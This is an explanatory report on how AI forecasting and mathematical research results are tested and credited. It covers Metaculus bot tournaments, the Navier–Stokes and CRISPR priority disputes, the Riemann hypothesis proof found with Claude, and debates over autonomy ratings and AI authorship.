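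Metaculus runs a fairer contest, because people answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, made predictions on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the ten bots that did best on the other questions into a team, so that lucky results on the shared questions would not affect which bots were chosen.

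*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, contains the newest results. On Metaculus's scoring scale, 0 means the two teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
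| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual people still outperform the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer Pros took the top four places. Bots do better as a team because averaging cancels some of their separate errors, but only if the weak ones are excluded. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

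Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest in which they compete alongside human forecasters. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer Cup on August 20 and that bots held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The results of the summer tournament support the claim that the best bots, as a team, equal the best humans, but not yet the claim that they beat them.

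### How this differs from testing on conjectures

A forecasting question will almost certainly get an answer. Organisers sometimes cancel one because its wording turns out to be unclear, but the share lost this way is small compared with the share of open problems that may have no solution. When a forecast is wrong, the organisers know that it was wrong and by how much.

Organisers of these tests also know roughly when the answers will arrive. CASP publishes its timetable in advance, and an entry appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submission. An open conjecture may be settled tomorrow or remain open for another century, so organisers can learn very little from a month without a solution.

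Partial credit makes each question more informative. In CASP, a GDT score of 70 is clearly better than one of 40, although both predictions are wrong in places. FrontierMath Erdős, by contrast, counts all 66 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra did not settle as zero, however close the model came. Among mathematical problems, those with a record to beat come closest to offering the kind of partial credit that CASP does.

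Forecasting tournaments can also measure people and AI systems on the same items. On a list of open conjectures, the human score is always zero because problems that people have solved are left off. Astra's two solutions therefore beat the human record on those 68 conjectures, but they do not show how many a group of mathematicians would have settled by working through the same list with a comparable budget. CASP instead compares predictions with laboratory measurements.

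First Proof's unpublished proofs and the unpublished experiments used to test Co-Scientist share some of these advantages. In both cases, though, somebody already knew the answer, so the organisers had to rely on that person to keep it secret. Questions about future events, such as elections, avoid this risk because nobody knows the answers yet.

### Luck and shared causes

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If somebody gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the forecast may still have been right, since that should occur three times in ten. Even over a dozen or so events, luck can affect the results a lot. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming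 that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. If she lost, both averages would rise by more than a quarter, to 0.108 and 0.130.

The 16 races were not independent tests either. Superforecasters gave the Democrats a better chance than Polymarket did in Iowa (52% against 43%), Ohio (85% against 74%) and Michigan (84% against 75%), and the Democrats won all three. By the Brier formula, these races account for roughly three-quarters of the superforecasters' lead. A national swing towards one party could have produced all three results, so the superforecasters may have made one correct judgement rather than three. Economic questions have the same problem, because one recession can affect unemployment, share prices and interest rates.

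Larger tournaments reduce the role of luck, but slowly. In spring 2026 the bot team's score of −1.25 had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so Metaculus would need about 830 similar questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 from zero, and more if many of them depended on the same events.

### Slow answers

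ForecastBench asks for some predictions ten years ahead, so a forecast made in 2024 may not be scored until 2034. The current standings therefore mostly measure short-range forecasting, and a system that predicts next month well may predict the next decade poorly. Even a wait of a few months is inconvenient because developers release new models so often.

Until the outcome of a market question is known, ForecastBench scores each forecast by comparing it with the crowd's latest one. This is reasonable because crowd forecasts tend to become more accurate as the date approaches, but until then it penalises a system that disagrees with the crowd and later turns out to be right.

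Some useful questions never get a complete answer. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Checking the answer directly would require seeing what happened both with and without the victory, and only one can occur. Alexander lists making such conditional forecasts among the abilities researchers still have to test.

### Answers that would have come anyway

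Prospective tests can use only questions that will be answered independently of the predictions. Tesla will publish its delivery figures whether or not a bot predicts them, and the laboratories that supply CASP's targets have almost finished their measurements when the contest begins. CASP therefore cannot include a protein whose structure no laboratory can measure, even if biologists would like to know that structure.

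AlphaFold 2 was useful because biologists could apply it to proteins that nobody was about to measure, and its scores in the CASP contest gave them a reason to trust those predictions. A good forecasting record can similarly justify trusting a system's predictions about new events. But a correct forecast only supplies an answer earlier than it would have arrived anyway, while a proof of an open conjecture may supply one that nobody else would have found.

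## Why were claimed AI breakthroughs disputed in 2025 and 2026?

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive mistakenly announced ten solutions as new when they were already in print. The biggest disputes of 2026 were about whether an AI system had reached its result independently of people working on the same problem, and how much its operators had helped it. Critics rarely showed that an announced result was wrong.

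### Ten solutions that were already in print

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

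The confusion came from the word "open". The website listed a problem as open if Bloom knew of no solution, which did not mean that nobody had solved it. Bloom is well informed but cannot have read every paper that might contain a solution, and a paper can settle a problem in passing without mentioning Erdős. Weil was right to post that GPT-5 had found solutions, but the problems had already been solved.

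Some critics then blamed the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own, and Futurism's *Do the Math* compared this to copying someone else's homework. According to Bloom, though, GPT-5 had searched the literature successfully, and the false claim was in Weil's announcement. Finding papers that the keeper of the list had missed is useful to mathematicians, but it isn't evidence that a model can solve an open problem.

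In August 2026 OpenAI announced another ten results, this time from an internal version of Astra. The problems had been open for at least a decade, and OpenAI published a Lean proof for each. One concerned groups, which describe symmetries mathematically. Since 1999 mathematicians had wondered whether every group could be approximated by shuffles of a finite deck of cards, and Astra constructed a group that cannot be. Three of the other problems came from Erdős. Lean can confirm that such results are true but not that they are new, so specialists' reactions matter. Bloom, who had objected to the 2025 claim, called these results "big news".

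A new solution can also rely on old ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that she and others had recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the proof did not credit. Wood would call that omission professional malpractice in a person who knew the papers. A model's omission is harder to judge because the model may have learned an idea in training without being able to name the source.

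### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The most serious dispute began on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed.

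If a fluid's motion starts smoothly, with no sudden jumps, will it stay smooth forever, or can its speed grow without limit in a finite time? Mathematicians call the second outcome a blowup. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blowup would mean that the equations no longer described the fluid. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion, and the difficulty is to decide whether it always prevents a blowup.

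Any of four answers would solve the official Navier–Stokes problem. Versions A and B require a proof that the fluid's motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it. Versions C and D require an example in which the motion breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a 166-page proof, establishes C and D. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth force confined to a limited region. The fluid's speed becomes unbounded at time 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

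The blowup happens in a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes ever more slender. If τ is the time remaining, the vortex core has

radius ≈ τ^(1/2)

height ≈ τ^(1/2 − h)

speed ≈ τ^(−1/2 − h),

up to constant factors, where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. As τ approaches 0, the speed therefore grows without limit. The core's energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed. The volume is the radius squared times the height, or τ^(3/2 − h), so the energy is about

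τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

Because h is so small, the exponent is positive and the core's energy shrinks to zero. Very little fluid is moving very fast.

A fast vortex can be made to satisfy the equations by setting the force f equal to whatever is left over when the vortex is substituted into them. It is hard to keep f smooth up to the moment of blowup. With this vortex alone, f would become infinite in a ring around the core. The proof adds small, rapidly varying pulses to the ring, which grow by drawing energy from the surrounding flow. The momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of f and leaves a smooth remainder.

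The proof is correct. OpenAI published a Lean version that anyone can check, and its formal statement closely follows one already in Google DeepMind's library. The proof settles the official problem but leaves open whether a fluid with no outside force can blow up. Howlett writes in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that most experts leave the force out when they state the problem, because they assumed it made no difference.

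### The people who were already close

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, had tried to use the force to produce a blowup. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Martínez-Zoroa developed the new approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. While most of the field looked for a blowup with computer simulations, they combined infinitely many well-behaved flows, called layers, into one flow that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of those forces was not smooth. By 2023 they had used the method on a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Solving the Millennium problem still required making the combined force smooth and dealing with viscosity.

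Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach about a year before the dispute. He worked with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. They used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in August obtained a blowup of the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof the most horrendous he had ever read. The two planned to rewrite the work for human readers before releasing it.

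Each side has published its own timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Obtain the Euler result | |
| August 22 | Have a Lean check of the proof | |
| August 28 | | Starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets the model to work |
| September 5 | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
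| September 6 | Buckmaster speaks with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| September 7 | Publish their results, just before midnight | |
| September 8 | | Publishes its proof |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company tried its model on every open Millennium problem and a few others. It gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents also worked on the Euler equations, and in about 50 hours they found a blowup that needs no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. At 88 hours after the start, the group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) used OpenAI's public prices to estimate that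 the Navier–Stokes work cost $6 million to $10 million.

### What Buckmaster alleged and OpenAI denied

Buckmaster alleged that news of the pair's progress had reached OpenAI, which then used the same method to solve the full problem. He became suspicious when OpenAI told him that its blowup was "forced", because he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. He and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

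Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," he said at a press briefing, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that neither people nor AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem, according to TNW.

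The two sides also disagree about their conversations on September 6. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck replies that he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be a co-author. He says he also didn't know how to give Alpöge access to OpenAI's internal model.

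When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was responding to slander, withdrew the remark immediately, and deeply regrets it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity and generosity. No independent party has checked either account of the conversations.

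In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck offered the pair all the academic credit and promised to share the prompts, which supports part of OpenAI's account. Bubeck says he believed at the time that the pair, too, had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only later that their result was for Euler. OpenAI now recognises that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

### How independent was the proof?

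OpenAI admits that rumours prompted the effort. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem is useful even without any mathematics, because it suggests that the problem is within reach and worth millions of dollars of computing. The pair's work therefore influenced OpenAI's timing. The dispute is over whether the pair's method also reached the agents.

The word "forced" is weak evidence that OpenAI's work depended on Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI says it gave its agents all four versions of the official problem, and versions C and D explicitly allow a force. A model working from that text could easily include a force, even though experts usually leave it out. The Euler result also suggests that the work was independent, because OpenAI's agents solved a version without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not claimed to do.

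On the other side, Howlett reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, though its Euler proof does not. OpenAI maintains that the proofs differ significantly. The resemblance might be innocent, since both teams could have drawn on public papers by the Madrid mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine concluded that both teams had relied heavily on the two mathematicians' work. Yet OpenAI's proof cites neither of them in its 16 references. If the agents used their ideas, the paper has the same fault that Wood found in the unit-distance proof.

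OpenAI's denials leave open the possibility that the model learned from the pair's data in training, without an agent searching user data. OpenAI says this is unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The pair had their Euler proof almost two weeks before OpenAI began training the new model, so the timing makes this possible but does not show that it happened. TNW points out that the answer depends on which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on that data. The agents' logs would also help by showing how the method emerged.

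How much people helped is easier to establish. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI itself says its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and encouraged different approaches. They also used Codex to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on, and the successful group received this kind of guidance. But Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much of the mathematics. If so, the solution was autonomous in the sense that its core ideas came from the AI system, though people managed the search closely.

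Buckmaster had not changed his mind by September 22, when NPR quoted him as saying there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more than it admitted, though he added that he might mean the agents rather than the company. Meanwhile, mathematicians had turned to the proof, which they believed was correct but found very hard to read. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. The haste had also hurt the quality of the pair's own papers, one of which Buckmaster described as "AI slop".

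Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on September 11 about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later, OpenAI announced an advisory group to help it review and share new results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the statement, is a member. The group will have no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new mathematics, and its announced role does not include investigating where the Navier–Stokes proof came from.

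### A discovery that another team had already made

Anthropic soon faced a similar complaint. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. In CRISPR, bacteria store fragments of viral DNA between repeated sequences and use enzymes to cut any DNA that matches. The agents had noticed an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses, but in early October nobody knew what the system did, according to Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

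Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had been sharing it with Claude. If Mestre is right about the match, the Copenhagen researchers found the system first, though Anthropic announced it first. Unlike the papers that GPT-5 found in 2025, the team's work could not have turned up in a literature search.

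Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). This is a firmer denial than OpenAI's because it covers training as well as direct access. If it is accurate, which outsiders cannot check, the Copenhagen team's conversations with Claude cannot explain the match.

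Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Viral genomes contain an enormous number of patterns, so if biologists told the agents which kind to look for, that instruction may account for much of the discovery, even without a leak. Coincidence is also possible, since two groups searching similar data for relatives of CRISPR may well find the same one. The prompts and the agents' logs would help distinguish these explanations.

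Google's Co-Scientist matched an unpublished result from Imperial College London, and the match counted in the system's favour because the researchers had set the question as a test. In the Copenhagen case, nobody had planned a test, and the researchers had put their work into the same company's product. As more scientists use AI models for unpublished research, later discoveries by those models will raise this doubt more often.

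### When the answer itself was wrong

Outright failures have been less prominent. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in the first batch of First Proof, the test built on unpublished research. After experts reviewed the proofs, OpenAI said at least five were probably correct but one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Because the attempts were public, specialists could find the error and OpenAI could correct its claim within days.

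Companies now often publish a Lean proof when they announce that a model has solved an open problem, which is probably one reason the largest disputes of 2026 were not about correctness. Experimental claims can't be checked this way, and errors in them can go uncorrected for years, as happened with the A-Lab's claims to have made new compounds.

### Six questions to ask about a new claim

A reader can often answer the first three questions below from public material. Answering the other three usually requires records that only the developer has, so a claim is more credible if the developer publishes those records.

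1. Is it the right statement? Compare what the system proved or measured with the original question, including any conditions that the headline leaves out. A Lean statement can also misstate the problem.
2. Is the proof right? For mathematics, look for a Lean proof that outsiders have checked or for reports from named specialists. For an experiment, look for a repeat by another laboratory.
3. Is the result new? A label such as "open" on a website is not enough. Somebody should have searched the literature again after seeing the solution, because the solution itself may suggest better search terms.
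4. Is it independent? Find out what the system could read, what its training data included, and whether anyone working on the same problem had given drafts to the developer's products. A statement that nobody looked at those drafts does not rule out training on them.
5. How much help did it have? People may have chosen the approach, passed ideas between agents or picked the best of many answers, even if they wrote none of the proof.
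6. How many attempts failed? One success means much more if the system tried two problems than if it tried two thousand, and announcements often leave the number out.

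## Who gets credit when people and AI solve a problem together?

When a person and a model solve a problem together, the solution is evidence about the model only so far as the model supplied the ideas. If a mathematician found the argument and the model wrote it up, for example, the solution shows that the model can write mathematics, not that it can discover any. Reaching a solution usually involves six jobs:

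- choosing the problem
- suggesting an approach
- finding the key step
- checking the argument
- formalizing it in Lean
- writing it up

A claim that AI solved the problem depends most on whether the AI came up with the approach and the key step. Who chose the problem can also matter a lot, because an expert may know which problems are close to being solved.

Even a full record of who did what may not give a fair way to divide the credit. If the mathematician and the model would each have failed without the other, neither has a definite percentage of the credit.

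### How Epoch AI ruled

Until September 2026, Epoch AI marked a problem in its open collection as solved by AI only if the AI had worked completely autonomously, and marked all other solved problems as solved by humans. On August 11 it applied this rule to the M23 problem, which Huang and colleagues had solved with AI. One of them said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another wrote that people had made some of the most important mathematical decisions. Epoch AI requires the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, so it credited the humans.

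The next day, Epoch AI provisionally ruled in favour of AI on the Hadamard matrix of order 668, although three people shared the credit with Claude. It promised to revise the ruling if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the core ideas.

Both rulings relied heavily on what the solvers said about their own work. The M23 team described its collaboration openly, and AI lost the credit. AI got credit for the Hadamard matrices, at least for now, after the team published them without explaining how it found them. A company that wants a solution to count for its model could therefore benefit from disclosing little about how the solution was found.

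On September 16 Epoch AI introduced the "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. It had seen several cases where people actively directed a model and would probably have failed without it. For analyses that allow only two categories, Epoch AI suggests counting these cases as AI solutions.

| Date in 2026 | Ruling | Effect on the number of AI solves |
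|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Humans solved M23 | None |
| August 12 | AI solved Hadamard 668, provisionally | Up by one |
| September 16 | People and AI jointly solved several problems | No increase if only autonomous solutions count; an increase if joint ones do too |

AI could be credited with solving zero, one or two of the M23 and Hadamard matrix problems. The count is one under the August rulings. It rises to two if M23 is ruled a joint solution and joint solutions count as AI solves. It falls to zero if the Hadamard team reports that people supplied core ideas and only autonomous solutions count. M23 was in the Major Advance tier, so the choice of rule also affects how important AI's solutions appear. Switching rules in September would make a chart of AI solves jump even if the models had not improved.

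### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s above 1, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If that is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never far off. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies an error below 550, and it implies a similar limit for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

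On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. The proof grew out of an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov counted points by constructing a function that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 can have fivefold zeros at no more than 20 points. Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers because they involve derivatives, and a whole number has no obvious derivative.

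Alpöge says he set the direction, which was to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In place of repeated zeros, the proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians and says there were tens of others like it. By his account, Claude found many of the key steps, and they formalized the proof together.

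The proof may have started from the work of a competitor's AI, which could then deserve some of the credit. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, and its first entry is an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant". OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model on October 6.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because it took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The timeline covers only six weeks, though Alpöge and Claude had been working on other mathematics for longer. An earlier experiment at Anthropic gives this argument some support. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model.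 Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half while he sent messages such as "keep going". The second attempt produced a new lower bound concerning the zeta function, but no proof of the hypothesis. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment took place in August, before OpenAI's October results, and Alpöge may have had a stronger model.

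Nobody seriously disputes that the proof is correct. It is a Lean library of 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release. Mathlib already contained the statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the library proves exactly that statement. Several kernels accepted the proof, and one of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped check its own work, although the kernels determined whether the proof was valid.

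### A million dollars and no obvious winner

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Its president, Martin Bridson, said in December that the institute had not decided who deserves the credit, according to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). Alpöge has not said whether he will claim the money. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

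The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require a solution to appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. No prize for the Riemann hypothesis is therefore possible before late 2028. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but defends their principles, which are correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

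Lean has verified that the proof is correct, but nobody yet understands it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Bridson says the institute will not pay until mathematicians have extracted enough knowledge that people can understand. People who had no part in finding the proof, and who won't receive the prize, will probably do much of that work.

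In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao argues that mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and give more credit to people who explain, referee and simplify proofs. Current practice is moving the other way. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed after the Navier–Stokes dispute that mathematicians now use a Lean file as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing a readable proof.

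If a solution depends crucially on insights that somebody else had already published, the prize rules allow the institute to mention that person in the citation or recommend including them in the award. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this rule and imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the approach of using a force.

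### A paper signed by Claude

On December 2, twelve days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic released a five-page paper with Claude as its author. It solves the invariant subspace problem, which is about operators. An operator is a rule that transforms lists of numbers while respecting addition and scaling, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves anything out of it. For finite lists of two or more complex numbers, every operator has an invariant subspace besides the trivial ones, zero and the whole space. This is because the operator only multiplies some nonzero list by a constant, so the multiples of that list form an invariant line.

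Infinite lists are harder. The operator that turns (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …) never just rescales a nonzero list, so it has no invariant line. But it turns any list that starts with 0 into another such list, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Mathematicians asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard setting for such infinite lists, has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Claude constructed a bounded operator on a Hilbert space with no such subspace.

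According to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the work in its release and says its own researchers read and confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three kernels and found that the formal statement matches the original problem.

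The company that makes Claude credits it with both the approach and the key step. If that credit is accurate, this result is stronger evidence of autonomous ability than the Riemann proof, even though the Riemann hypothesis is more famous.

### Grading autonomy

In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose a scale modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. They developed it to describe results from Aletheia, a mathematics agent at Google DeepMind. One axis measures how much the AI did, and the other measures how much the result matters, from 0 (suitable as a student exercise) to 4 (a once-in-a-generation breakthrough). The examples below are all at level 2, good enough for a research journal.

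| Autonomy level | Source of the core mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | People, with minor help from AI | A paper on decision-making algorithms, in which Aletheia improved one bound |
| C | People and AI, both essential | A paper on independent sets, in which Aletheia proposed a strategy and people proved the results |
| A | AI, without essential human intervention | A paper that calculates "eigenweights", certain constants in arithmetic geometry |

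Rating autonomy and significance separately helps prevent the common mistake of confusing them, because a result can be fully autonomous and still trivial. Feng and colleagues rated Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem #1051 as A1, meaning that AI found it alone but it falls short of a research paper.

Alpöge's proof would presumably be C4, but level C covers quite different collaborations. In the independent-sets paper, the AI supplied the strategy and people worked out the details, whereas Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude did most of the rest. A reader who wants to know whether models can plan research would draw opposite conclusions from these two cases.

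The levels also depend on guesses about what people could have done alone. Feng and colleagues put the paper on decision-making algorithms at level H partly because its human authors could have supplied Aletheia's contribution themselves. Yet they report that Aletheia's bound was better than any the mathematicians had found.

Credit is also hard to assign when a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the model never states it. Feng and colleagues rate this as H even if the research might not have happened without the conversation. Epoch AI bases its label on whether AI was instrumental, so it might label the same result "human + AI".

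Any scale for rating AI's contribution depends on people reporting honestly what happened. Feng and colleagues, who rated their own employer's system, point out that AI companies have an obvious incentive to exaggerate what their models did, and that mathematicians now have one too, because crediting AI attracts publicity.

### Should a model be an author?

Acknowledging AI in mathematics papers has quickly become common. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints on arXiv did so in April 2026 and 25% in August. In August, 6% of new preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Because the survey counts acknowledgements, the rise may partly reflect greater openness about using AI rather than greater use.

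Acknowledging a model is different from naming it as an author. In January 2023, Nature and its sister journals ruled that AI tools could not be authors because an author has to take responsibility for the work. That month, arXiv also told researchers not to list such tools as authors and to report any significant use of them. If Anthropic submits the invariant subspace paper to a journal with a rule like Nature's, the paper will need a human author.

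Feng and colleagues apply the same principle to the eigenweights paper, which has a human author even though AI generated all its mathematics. They argue that a model cannot bear an author's responsibility for everything in a paper, including whether it cites earlier work properly, which no formal proof can guarantee.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* treats credit as a matter of professional values. It appeared in June 2026, a month after OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture. Sixteen mathematicians wrote it, and more than 130 people had signed it by the time it appeared, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Its advice to researchers includes disclosing the tools they use, taking care over attribution and affirming "the humanity of authorship", according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians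 address artificial intelligence*. The declaration also warns that publicity for AI results often undervalues the earlier human work that made the tools possible. Listing a model as an author could make this worse, since the model's name is also a product name.

The case for naming a model is that when it has supplied all the mathematics, listing only humans as authors credits them with ideas they did not have. The blog Silicon Reckoner reports that the mathematician Tim Gowers has not endorsed the declaration and objects to its passage on human authorship. Gowers has long thought it very likely that mathematics will eventually no longer need mathematicians. Bachman makes a more practical objection in *The Leiden Declaration*, arguing that mathematicians would do better to develop new forms of recognition and new expectations for attribution than to try to preserve their existing culture.

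A statement of what each person and AI model did would be more useful for measuring AI than a byline, whether or not the byline includes a model such as Claude. A byline doesn't show who suggested the approach or who found the key step. A journal could require such a statement and still insist that a person take responsibility for the paper.

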